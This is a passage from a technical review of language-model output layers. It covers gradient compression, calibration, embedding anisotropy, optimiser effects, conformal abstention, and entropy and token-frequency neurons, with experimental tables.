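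The full-rank model needed about 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model had after 11 billion, a 16-fold difference. The table gives the final average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks and the perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Rank of W | Average accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0% | 407 |
| 128 | 46.3% | 73 |
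| 512 | 49.2% | 43 |
| 1,024 | 50.4% | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 50.5% | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8% | 37.3 |

Most of the damage occurs at ranks lower than any current large model uses. Raising the rank from 1,024 to 4,096 added only 0.4 points of accuracy, although the loss on held-out text still fell noticeably with each increase.

In describing the models, Godey and Artzi call the gap "attributable to the gradient bottleneck alone", but lowering the rank of W also limits which distributions the model can express. With 49,152 tokens and rank 32, the estimate for random embeddings allows only one or two equally likely tokens. A model that can hardly express an even split between three tokens would have a high loss even with a perfect training signal. The models also range from 1.8 to 2.0 billion parameters, though Godey and Artzi consider this difference too small to explain the results.

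### Separating the forward and backward effects

Murugan (2026) tests the two effects separately in a published reply, *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* He trained models that compute their logits with the full output matrix and update that matrix as usual, but send the gradient back to h through a lower-rank copy. Comparing these with models whose output matrix has low rank in both the forward and backward passes shows how much of the harm comes from the backward pass. The figures give the increase in loss relative to ordinary training, averaged over five runs.

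| Model | Rank kept | Backward path only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts bytes, d = 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Predicts tokens, d = 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Compressing the gradient does harm in itself, but it accounts for only between a third and a half of the total harm when the matrix keeps half its rank, and about two thirds in the most severe case. If large models behave the same way, a substantial part of Godey and Artzi's 16-fold gap comes from the limit on what the output layer can express. That is a considerable extrapolation, since the larger of Murugan's models has 2.26 million parameters and was trained on 1.23 million tokens.

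Murugan also removed the part of the signal that never reaches h from the update to W, while leaving the gradient for h unchanged. This raised the loss by 0.625, more than any other change to the byte-level model, so ordinary training depends heavily on that part of the signal.

In another test, Murugan gave the byte-level model up to 3,840 extra output classes that were never the right answer, raising the total from 256 to as many as 4,096. The loss hardly changed. This is weaker evidence, because a model can quickly learn to give such classes almost no probability, and they then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, whereas real tokens do occur and keep contributing.

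A shortage of examples could also explain the failure on SpamLang at large V. The total amount of training text was fixed, so a larger vocabulary left fewer texts for each symbol, about 5 with 131,072 symbols against 39 with 16,384. Murugan trained a simple model to map each symbol to another fixed symbol, with 128 training positions per symbol in every case. Accuracy was 100% when these positions came from 128 separate texts, but 27% when they came from two texts of 64 repeats. This evidence isn't conclusive, because SpamLang requires only copying, which a transformer could in principle learn once for all symbols, while the mapping has to be learned separately for each symbol.

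Attempts to restore the lost signal have not worked. Murugan tried several extra routes for carrying it to earlier layers, but none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. Godey and Artzi tried making the columns of W closer to perpendicular, penalising updates that strayed from the full gradient, and sending the signal back through a different matrix, but all three slowed training. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), they report better results from an output layer that can copy tokens from the context, but this layer also makes copying easier to express, so the improvement may not come from restoring the signal.

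The compression does occur, and it slows training when it is severe. The evidence that it does much harm at the widths of current large models is weak, because the only large experiment also changed what the models could express.

### Underconfidence or overconfidence?

Neither study reports an ECE or a Brier score for its language models. Zucchet and colleagues say that a model should be well calibrated, but they measure KL divergence from the true distribution, which combines calibration error with grouping loss. Godey and Artzi measure loss and accuracy. A model that learns more slowly has a higher loss, but it isn't necessarily less calibrated. For example, a model that always outputs the overall token frequencies is calibrated despite its high loss.

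A calibrated model can have excess entropy, so the excess entropy on the TinyStories language doesn't prove underconfidence. A strongly calibrated model's average entropy equals its average loss, which can't be lower than the true entropy. With equal numbers of T-junctions and crossroads, the model with one hidden number was strongly calibrated and still had excess entropy. A fair test of underconfidence would compare the model's entropy with its own loss.

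Suppose a word pair has ten equally likely continuations, and the model spreads 10% of the probability evenly over the other 1,990 words. Its entropy is 3.16 nats and its loss is 2.41, so it is underconfident on this pair. Each of the ten continuations gets 9% instead of 10%, so a test of the top prediction would find a gap of only one percentage point. But the model may make the same prediction for many similar pairs, and if some of the other words follow those pairs, the 10% could be correct on average. Zucchet and colleagues report errors pair by pair, so we can't tell from their results whether the model is underconfident overall or calibrated on average.

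Sampling noise has the opposite effect. When the true split is even and the model gives 73% and 27%, its entropy is too low, and its top token is right only half the time. On the TinyStories language, the entropy was too high overall, so the probability on implausible words must have outweighed this effect.

The gradient for W doesn't pass through Wᵀ, so W receives the full error signal, including the part in the null space of Wᵀ. This gives some protection against consistently overpredicting or underpredicting a token. Once W has reached its best value for the training text, the average of (p_model(i) − p_true(i)) · h over all contexts is zero for every token i. If some linear combination of the entries of h has the same nonzero value in every context, each token's average predicted probability must then equal its actual frequency. A model can still give "mug" too much probability in some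 contexts, but only if it gives it too little in others.

These findings concern token probabilities and apply only indirectly to confidence in an answer. In Zucchet and colleagues' laws, k counts the continuations plausible in the text itself. A question about an obscure person's birthday has one correct date, so k is 1, even if the model hasn't learned the date. To be calibrated, the model should spread its probability over many dates, in proportion to how often each is correct for people about whom it has learned equally little. Neither study tests whether a narrow output layer makes that harder to learn.

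## Anisotropy, from GPT-2 to the small Pythia models

A model may not make full use of its d hidden dimensions. Vectors are isotropic if they spread evenly over all directions, and anisotropic otherwise. In an extreme case of anisotropy, all the hidden vectors would point in nearly the same direction, and a width of 768 might be much less useful in practice. Researchers have reported anisotropy in output embeddings, input embeddings and the hidden vectors of every layer. A finding about one of these sets may not hold for the others, and the sets affect probabilities differently.

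### Cosines and spectra

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The most common measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity of random pairs, which is close to 0 for isotropic vectors.

This average shows how far the vectors lean to one side. Scale each of n vectors to length 1 and call the results û₁ to ûₙ. The cosines of all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, add up to

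Σᵢ Σⱼ ûᵢ · ûⱼ = |Σᵢ ûᵢ|².

The average cosine over all n² pairs is the squared length of the mean of the scaled vectors, so an average cosine of 0.36 means that this mean has a length of 0.6.

A single large coordinate can determine the average cosine between hidden vectors. Suppose the vectors have 768 coordinates, of which 767 are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, while the last is always 50. The dot product of two such vectors averages 2,500 and their squared length is about 3,267, so the average cosine is 0.77, even though the other 767 coordinates are isotropic. If the last coordinate is instead 50 or −50 with equal probability, the average cosine drops to 0, although every vector still lies fairly close to a single line.

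Measures based on the spectrum, the set of singular values or eigenvalues, look at how the vectors vary. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, subtract the mean vector and then compute σ₁² / Σσᵢ², the share of the remaining variance that lies along the strongest direction. On the two made-up sets, this measure and the average cosine give opposite results:

| Last coordinate | Average cosine | Share of variance in strongest direction |
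|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 0.77 | 0.001 |
| 50 or −50 at random | 0 | 0.77 |

*Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix divided by the smallest. It first adds a small constant to every eigenvalue so that none is zero. When the smallest eigenvalues are close to zero, the result depends heavily on that constant.

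### From a translation model to DeepSeek-V3

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) studied the output embeddings of a transformer they had trained to translate between English and German. The model used the same matrix for its input embeddings. Almost all pairs of embeddings had a positive cosine similarity, and in a two-dimensional projection the embeddings formed a narrow cone on one side of the origin. Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method for learning word vectors, spread out around the origin, as did the class vectors of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Gao and colleagues concluded that the cone limits what a language model can express.

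Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine similarity between hidden vectors in the 12-layer GPT-2. The average for random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. In that last layer, the vectors for the same word in two different contexts were hardly more similar than those for two random words, so the small differences between vectors still carried a lot of information about context.

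Razzhigaev and colleagues tested decoders, the type of transformer that predicts the next token. In these models, which included GPT-2, Llama 2 and Falcon, anisotropy was instead highest in the middle layers. This doesn't contradict Ethayarajh's result, because Razzhigaev and colleagues subtract the mean, and a high average cosine comes from the mean.

Model size affects anisotropy most in the last layer. In their study of why small models underperform, Godey and colleagues measured average cosines in the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma families. Most layers were anisotropic to some extent at every size, but the last layer was either nearly isotropic or highly anisotropic. Among the Pythia models, only those with 160 million parameters or fewer had a highly anisotropic last layer.

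Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared the input embeddings of six recent models, ranging from 135 million to 671 billion parameters:

| Model | Average cosine | Length of mean embedding |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than any of the others except SmolLM2. That comparison uses the length of the mean embedding, which doubles if every embedding doubles in length, even though their directions stay the same. By average cosine, GPT-OSS-120B ranks fourth. If the embeddings within each model had about equal lengths, the two columns would imply embedding lengths of about 98 in GPT-OSS-120B and 1 in Llama-3.2-1B, so GPT-OSS-120B's large mean probably reflects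 longer embeddings.

The three largest models in the table have average cosines of 0.05 or less, so a narrow cone is not a general feature of modern embedding tables. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B have separate output matrices, so their figures describe only the input embeddings. SmolLM2, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B also use their input embedding table as the output matrix W.

### What a shared vector does to probabilities

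Suppose all output embeddings share a vector a, so that the embedding of token i is wᵢ = a + uᵢ. Its logit is then

zᵢ = a · h + uᵢ · h.

The term a · h is the same for every token, so it cancels in softmax and a has no effect on the probabilities, however long it is.

In the tea example from the first section, the output embeddings were (1, 0) for "cup", (0, 1) for "mug" and (1, −2) for "bowl", with h = (2, 1). Adding (100, 0) to all three makes them (101, 0), (100, 1) and (101, −2). Every pair now has a cosine above 0.999, although "mug" and "bowl" pointed in nearly opposite directions before. The logits all rise by 200, from 2, 1 and 0 to 202, 201 and 200, so the probabilities are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A cone of output embeddings therefore doesn't by itself limit what a model can express, contrary to Gao and colleagues' conclusion.

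The shared term cancels completely only in exact arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, numbers between 128 and 256 come in steps of 1. A logit of 200.4 rounds to 200, so a large shared term can erase small differences between tokens' logits.

Now suppose the hidden vectors share a vector b, so that h = b + g, where only g depends on the context. The logit is

zᵢ = wᵢ · b + wᵢ · g.

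Here the first term differs between tokens but is the same in every context, so it gives each token a fixed bias that the context can strengthen or outweigh. A model can use this bias to make rare tokens unlikely by default.

Hidden vectors with high cosine similarity can still produce very different predictions. For example, the hidden vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) from two contexts have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, with output embeddings (0, 3) and (0, −3), their logits are 3 and −3 in the first context and −3 and 3 in the second. The first token gets a probability of 99.75% in the first context and 0.25% in the second. The shared part of the hidden vectors, (10, 0), is perpendicular to both embeddings, so it doesn't affect the logits.

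If the first token's embedding were (0.2, 3), the shared part would add 2 to its logit in both contexts. This would multiply its odds by e², or about 7.4, and raise its probabilities to 99.97% and 1.8%.

A shared hidden vector can even help with pooled calibration. As described in the section on training, when W is at its best value, each token's average predicted probability equals its actual frequency if some linear combination of the entries of h has the same nonzero value in every context. The first coordinate in this example meets that condition because it is always 10. A model whose hidden vectors averaged to zero would not necessarily have such a coordinate.

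If normalisation fixes the length of h, a high average cosine between hidden vectors limits how much h can vary with context. When all hidden vectors have length L and an average cosine of c, the part that varies with context has a typical length of L√(1 − c), or a tenth of L when c is 0.99. The model can compensate with longer output embeddings, but small errors in h then change the logits more.

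Anisotropy limits the possible distributions if the hidden vectors vary little around their mean in most directions. If g varies in only r directions, the matrix of logits has rank at most r + 1, whatever the nominal width. This problem can be detected from the spectrum of the hidden vectors, but not from their average cosine. Even the spectrum isn't enough to determine how limited the distributions are, because W may map some of the variation almost to zero. The next section describes neurons that use such directions.

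### Rare tokens and the optimiser

Gao and colleagues explain the cone of output embeddings by considering a token that never occurs in the training text. Each training step moves the embedding of the correct token towards h and all other embeddings away from it, so this token's embedding always moves away from h. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden vector, the loss keeps falling however far the embedding moves that way. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden vectors doesn't contain the origin. Gao and colleagues argue that this condition is very likely to hold in models with layer normalisation.

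Rare tokens behave in much the same way, and more than 90% of words in the translation data had a frequency below one in ten thousand. Because most rare tokens move away from nearly the same hidden vectors, their embeddings end up close together.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete. The gradient for a token's embedding is the token's predicted probability times the hidden state h, minus h if the token is the correct one. The predicted probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients for all tokens add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never moves the mean embedding, however many rare tokens there are.

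Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that for a token's embedding, this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is a hundred times rarer than another, its embedding therefore moves about ten times as far for the same gradient.

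In the tea example with "mug" as the next word, the steps for "cup", "mug" and "bowl" were −0.67, 0.76 and −0.09 times h, which add up to zero. If "bowl" were a hundred times rarer than the other two, Adam would make its step ten times larger relative to theirs, or −0.90. The total would then be −0.81, so the mean embedding would move away from h.

When "bowl" is the next word, its enlarged step points toward the hidden vector instead. Steps in the two directions balance over time if the model gives "bowl" the right average probability. But an untrained model gives every token a probability of about 1/V, which is too high for rare tokens, so at first their enlarged steps mostly point away from the hidden vectors.

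To test whether the optimiser causes the shift in output embeddings, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained GPT-2-style models with 125 million parameters. With standard Adam, the length of the mean embedding was 67 to 82% of the average length of an embedding, and this ratio grew with more training. When they used gradient descent with momentum for the embeddings and Adam for everything else, the ratio was only 1 to 2%. This is good evidence that the optimiser causes the shift, because only the embeddings' optimiser changed. The result doesn't explain anisotropy in the hidden vectors.

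### Attention and learning dynamics

Self-attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text, may also cause anisotropy. Each position has a query vector and a key vector. Softmax turns the dot products of a position's query with the keys of other positions into weights, which determine how much information it takes from each. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that training favours sharp attention, in which a few positions get most of the weight, and that this makes the vectors drift in a shared direction.

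They first tested whether anisotropy requires rare tokens. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes have very small vocabularies, yet their hidden vectors were at least as anisotropic as those of ordinary language models. In the speech models they tested, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Results for image models varied. Some transformers were nearly isotropic, and most convolutional networks, which don't use self-attention, were isotropic.

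Adding a shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer made attention sharper as the vector got longer, though short vectors had little effect. Across a BERT model's training checkpoints, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in later ones. Attention became sharper over the same period.

The cancellation in softmax helps to explain how drift could sharpen attention. A vector shared by all keys adds the same amount to every score for a given query, so it doesn't change the weights. But a vector shared by all queries favours some keys over others whatever the query, just as a shared hidden vector favours some tokens. Drift in the queries can therefore sharpen attention, but larger scores alone don't necessarily do so. The experiments don't establish that sharp attention requires this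 drift, because a model could also sharpen attention through the parts of the queries and keys that vary.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) look for a cause of anisotropy in how the geometry develops during training. They treat related embeddings as points near a curved surface and argue that frequent tokens stay close to its centre, where the surface looks almost flat. Training then mostly strengthens the few directions that lie along the surface.

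As a check, they tracked embeddings across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less. The correlation between the logarithm of a token's frequency and its embedding's average distance from its mean position was about −0.5. In the two EuroBERT models, which predict masked words, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1. Adam's larger steps for rare tokens could also contribute to this pattern.

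Bernas and colleagues then estimated the directions along the surface from the models' activations. These directions contained an unusually large share of the gradient, and more of its anisotropy than the same number of directions perpendicular to the surface. This suggests a feedback loop in which training strengthens directions that are already strong, but a correlation between activations and gradients doesn't show what started the loop.

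These causes are compatible. Rare tokens and Adam account for much of the shift in output embeddings, while attention is a plausible source of the shared direction in hidden vectors. Weight tying, which uses one matrix for both input and output embeddings, may link the two effects. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cite Machina and Mercer, who found that large Pythia models were more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to separate input and output matrices. But the small Pythia models also have separate matrices, and their last layers are highly anisotropic, so weight tying can't fully explain the anisotropy.

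### Small Pythia models late in training

The small Pythia models became worse at predicting text late in training. Godey and colleagues call this saturation and link it to both anisotropy and the softmax bottleneck. They measured the loss of successive checkpoints on 50,000 tokens from the Pile, the models' training corpus. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell and then rose. They also predicted the small models' performance from a curve fitted to the larger ones, and the small models' final checkpoints did 8% worse than predicted on average.

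Benchmarks showed a similar decline. These are the results for Pythia-160M, which has d = 768:

| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| WikiText, perplexity | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| SciQ, accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-easy, accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |

The average cosine between the last-layer hidden vectors rose abruptly at about the point where performance began to fall. The singular values of W, which measure how strongly it scales different directions in h, changed at about the same time. In the small models, they gradually became nearly equal, and then one suddenly grew much larger than the rest. In the larger models, they were more stable.

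Godey and colleagues attribute these changes to hidden vectors that are too narrow for the distributions the models must learn. They cite their own experiment in which they restricted the rank of the output matrix and performance dropped noticeably below a rank of about 1,000. The models with up to 160 million parameters have widths of 128 to 768, and the 410-million-parameter model has a width of 1,024, so the threshold roughly matches the sizes at which saturation occurs.

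The match doesn't establish that the bottleneck caused the decline. Pythia-160M had the same width at its best checkpoint as at the end, so the better result was possible at that width. Width can explain why a small model's best loss is high, but the later rise in loss must also depend on the training process. Gradient compression in the output layer is one possible cause, though the share of the gradient lost barely changed while OLMo-2-1B was training. Pythia-410M's loss rose without a highly anisotropic last layer, so saturation doesn't require high anisotropy.

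The large singular value is not necessarily harmful. If it came only from a vector shared by all rows of W, its effect would cancel in the softmax. Godey and colleagues suspect that it is related to token frequency. If so, a direction shared by the hidden vectors would give common tokens a fixed advantage, and the model's predictions might be moving closer to the overall token frequencies and depending less on context. Such a shift would raise the grouping loss but not necessarily the calibration error, because a model that doesn't use context can still be strongly calibrated.

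The fall in accuracy shows that calibration alone doesn't explain the decline. But the study measures loss and benchmark performance, so it doesn't show how much of the extra loss is calibration error. The Pythia checkpoints are public, so anyone could estimate this by comparing the calibration of the best and final checkpoints.

### Remedies, and whether isotropy helps

The simplest remedy is centring, which subtracts the mean embedding from every row of W. Centring a trained model doesn't change its predictions, but centring during training can make it more stable by keeping the shared part of the logits small. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) identifies anisotropic embeddings as an important cause of logits growing out of control. In small-scale experiments, centring did better than two common methods, weight decay and a penalty called z-loss. It did about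 as well as soft-capping, which limits the size of logits by passing them through a non-linear function.

Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between embeddings to the training loss as a penalty. This lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 by 2.0 points and raised translation scores by about one point on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Subtracting a shared vector from every row of the output matrix would lower the average cosine without changing any prediction, so the gains can't come from removing a limit on what the output layer can express. They may come from easier training or from better input embeddings, since the model used the same matrix for input and output.

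The penalty doesn't ensure that the embeddings spread out. If half of them pointed one way along a line and half the other way, their average cosine would be about zero. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues prove that degeneration can still occur under this penalty. In *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, Huang, Huang and colleagues directly guide the singular values of W to decline slowly, so that a few directions don't dominate.

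Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose Coupled Adam, an optimiser that replaces each token's running average of squared gradients with the mean over the whole vocabulary. All embeddings then have the same effective learning rate, and the updates from the output layer again add up to zero. The table gives results for standard Adam and then Coupled Adam, with one training run for each. The second column is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of an embedding.

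| Parameters and training tokens | Relative length of mean | Loss | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | 0.45 → 0.03 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 40.2% → 39.6% |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion | 0.40 → 0.06 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 45.1% → 44.1% |
| 1.3 billion, 105 billion | 0.43 → 0.09 | 2.278 → 2.277 | 44.6% → 44.7% |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | 0.41 → 0.14 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 49.0% → 49.2% |

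The embedding geometry changed a lot, but the predictions hardly changed. The models with more isotropic embeddings were slightly worse when trained on less text, and level or very slightly better when trained on four times as much. The gains were larger in small models, reaching 0.06 nats for a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

In another experiment, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk varied the learning rate of the embeddings over a wide range. An isotropy score, which is 1 for perfectly isotropic embeddings, ranged from 0.01 to 0.97, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. This shows that a poor isotropy score can accompany a normal loss. It is weaker evidence that isotropy itself doesn't matter, because the score also falls when embeddings become longer. The length of the mean embedding was never more than 6% of the average embedding length, so none of these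 models had embeddings that lay in a narrow cone.

Other work casts doubt on the value of isotropy. Razzhigaev and colleagues cite a study by Ding and co-workers that tested several methods of "isotropy calibration" (adjusting the vectors, not the probabilities) and found no statistically significant improvement on language tasks. Bernas and colleagues cite evidence that full isotropy can conflict with forming clusters, which help a linear layer tell classes apart. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot wrote in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) that anisotropy "has not been shown to be an issue in language modeling". In a later study of small models, they called it a symptom of saturation when it occurs in the last layer.

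Zang and colleagues argue that anisotropy does make models less able. Their initial measure of how compactly a model's hidden vectors are distributed had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with benchmark performance across 18 open models. Adjusting the measure for anisotropy raised the correlation to 0.97. This suggests that the spectrum contains information about a model's ability. But the models came from three families that differ in their data and training, so the comparison can't show that reducing anisotropy would improve any of them.

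These results don't establish whether a remedy for anisotropy improves calibration. Gao and colleagues' main results are perplexity and translation quality. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report loss, accuracy, word similarity and the geometry of the embeddings, but don't measure calibration. Calibration could have improved even though their losses barely changed, because a rise in grouping loss could have offset a fall in calibration error. A direct test would compare the calibration of both tokens and answers in otherwise identical models trained with and without the remedy.

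### Using the cone to decide when to abstain

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the shared directions to estimate uncertainty and aims to make a model withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. For each layer, the method computes the mean hidden vector for questions the model answered correctly and the mean for those it answered incorrectly. The angles between a new hidden vector and these two means form the anisotropy signal. Xu and colleagues describe the two groups as questions inside and outside the model's training distribution, but the method groups questions by whether the model answered them correctly.

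They add two other signals to this one. One measures how much each layer's feed-forward block, which they regard as the main store of factual knowledge, contributes to the hidden vector. The other measures how far the hidden vector turns from step to step. A classifier trained on labelled answers uses all three signals and the token probabilities to give each answer an uncertainty score. The model answers only if this score is below a threshold.

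The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to guarantee error rates. Ignoring a small correction for the number of examples, the guarantee is

accuracy on answered questions ≥ (share of correct answers kept / share of questions answered) × overall accuracy.

For example, suppose a model would be right on half of all questions but answers only half of them, and keeps at least 75% of its correct answers. It is then right on at least 75% of the questions it answers. A better uncertainty score helps by keeping more of the correct answers at the same threshold.

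The table shows AUROC for Gemma-3-4B, where 0.5 means the score is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The middle column shows the best result on each dataset among eight existing methods.

| Dataset | Token probabilities alone | Best existing method | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
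| Simple Questions | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| SciQ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

On average across the six datasets, 75% of the answers the method did not withhold were correct, the highest figure among the methods compared. Part of this advantage may come from supervision, since the method learned from labelled answers to 80% of the questions in each dataset, while most of the existing methods in the table use no labels. Scrambling any one signal lowered AUROC by a similar amount, so the anisotropy signal contributed to the improvement but was not its main source.

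The method only needs the hidden vectors for correct and incorrect answers to have different mean directions; the vectors don't have to form a narrow cone. Its results show that hidden vectors can contain information about whether an answer is right that the token probabilities don't fully reflect, even in a space that Xu and colleagues describe as strongly anisotropic. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks answers, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that the model's own probabilities are calibrated.

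## Neurons that adjust confidence without changing the prediction

Trained output matrices map a few directions of h almost to zero, so movement along them hardly changes any logit directly. Some neurons in the last layer add their output mainly along these directions. Because of a normalisation step just before the output matrix, this raises or lowers the model's confidence without favouring any particular token.

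### Normalisation and the size of the logits

The last layer of a transformer produces a vector x, and normalisation turns it into the hidden vector h that W multiplies. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Llama models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the centring and the shift. Before the learned scales and shifts, both methods give every vector the same length, √d. Doubling x therefore leaves h unchanged, but if only one part of x grows, the division shrinks the other parts.

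Suppose that two tokens have output embeddings (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and that, for simplicity, normalisation scales x to length 1. Multiplying by W drops the second coordinate, because both embeddings are zero there. In the table, only that coordinate of x changes.

| x | Length of x | h | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 5) | 13 | (0.92, 0.38) | 1.85, −1.85 | 97.6%, 2.4% |
| (12, 16) | 20 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.20, −1.20 | 91.7%, 8.3% |
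| (12, 35) | 37 | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.65, −0.65 | 78.5%, 21.5% |

The first token stays ahead, but its lead shrinks. Without normalisation, the logits would be 24 and −24 in every row.

More generally, let u be the part of x that affects the logits and n a perpendicular part that W maps to zero. The logits are then proportional to Wu / √(|u|² + |n|²), so adding n has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to √(1 + |n|²/|u|²). Unlike a temperature set by the user, this one can vary with context.

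Reducing confidence from the first row to the second raises the loss by 0.06 nats if the first token comes next and lowers it by 1.23 nats if the second does. The change therefore lowers the average loss if the first token is right less than about 95% of the time.

### Finding entropy neurons

A neuron in a feed-forward block has an activation, which depends on the context, and a fixed list of d output weights. The block multiplies the weights by the activation and adds the result to x. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied entropy neurons, which Gurnee and co-workers had named. These have large output weights but little direct effect on the differences between logits.

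Stolfo and colleagues looked for these neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small by computing the cosine between each neuron's output weights and every token's output embedding. If these cosines have low variance, the neuron shifts all logits by similar amounts, which has little direct effect on the softmax output. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that has them despite this small effect is probably useful in some other way. They selected six neurons with large weights and low variance.

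The weights of these six neurons point almost entirely in directions that W maps to nearly zero. The singular values of GPT-2 Small's output matrix drop sharply to almost zero at about the 755th of 768, so the last dozen or so directions form an effective null space. These directions are in the space of h, while the null space of Wᵀ discussed in earlier sections is in the space of logits.

Stolfo and colleagues then tested whether the neurons act through normalisation. They fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text, which gives the neuron's total effect. They repeated this while holding the standard deviation in LayerNorm at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The two results hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but the direct effect of the entropy neurons was much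 smaller than their total effect, and sometimes only a small fraction of it.

They found entropy neurons in seven models, the largest being Llama 2 7B. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. In those models, much of the effect must come from direct changes to the logits.

### Hedging in repeated text

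Neuron 2378, one of the six in GPT-2 Small, has an especially strong effect. It slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

The effect is clearest in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens of web text twice in a row. During the second copy, the model could predict each token by looking back at the first, so its loss and entropy fell. When they stopped neuron 2378 from rising above its average in the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to a further 70%. In ordinary web text with a repeated six-token phrase, the same intervention lowered entropy by up to 20%. Some caution makes sense in such passages, because a text that has mentioned "Mr. Smith" may later mention a different "Mr."

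The neuron seems to respond to the repetition itself. Transformers copy repeated text with the help of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Disabling the most important induction head lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to 4. Replacing that head's output with its average during repeated text, which removes most information about the particular token to copy, left the activation at about 8.

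These experiments measure loss and entropy, not calibration error, so they show that the neuron lowers the model's confidence but not whether the resulting confidence matches the model's accuracy.

### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered neurons that move predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. They first found these token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M. The more uncertain this model was, the closer its predictions tended to be to the overall frequencies.

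These neurons change the logits partly by adding a multiple, s, of each token's log-frequency. This multiplies each token's probability by its frequency to the power s, before the probabilities are normalized. With s = 0.1, if one token is 100 times as common as another, its odds against the other are multiplied by 100^0.1, or about 1.6. Unlike scaling all the logits by the same positive factor, this can change which token ranks first.

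One neuron in Pythia 410M unexpectedly brings predictions closer to the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to favour common tokens more than their frequency justifies. In repeated text, however, this neuron made the model more confident, so its effect depends on the context.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that W contains the pattern these neurons use. For each model, they searched for one hidden vector whose logits match the log-frequencies of the most common 70% of tokens. The best vector explained 92% of the variance in log-frequency in Llama 3.1 405B and 75 to 81% in the Pythia models. A random matrix of the same shape as Llama's would allow about 18%. Any neuron or attention head that adds to x along this direction changes how strongly the prediction depends on token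 frequency.

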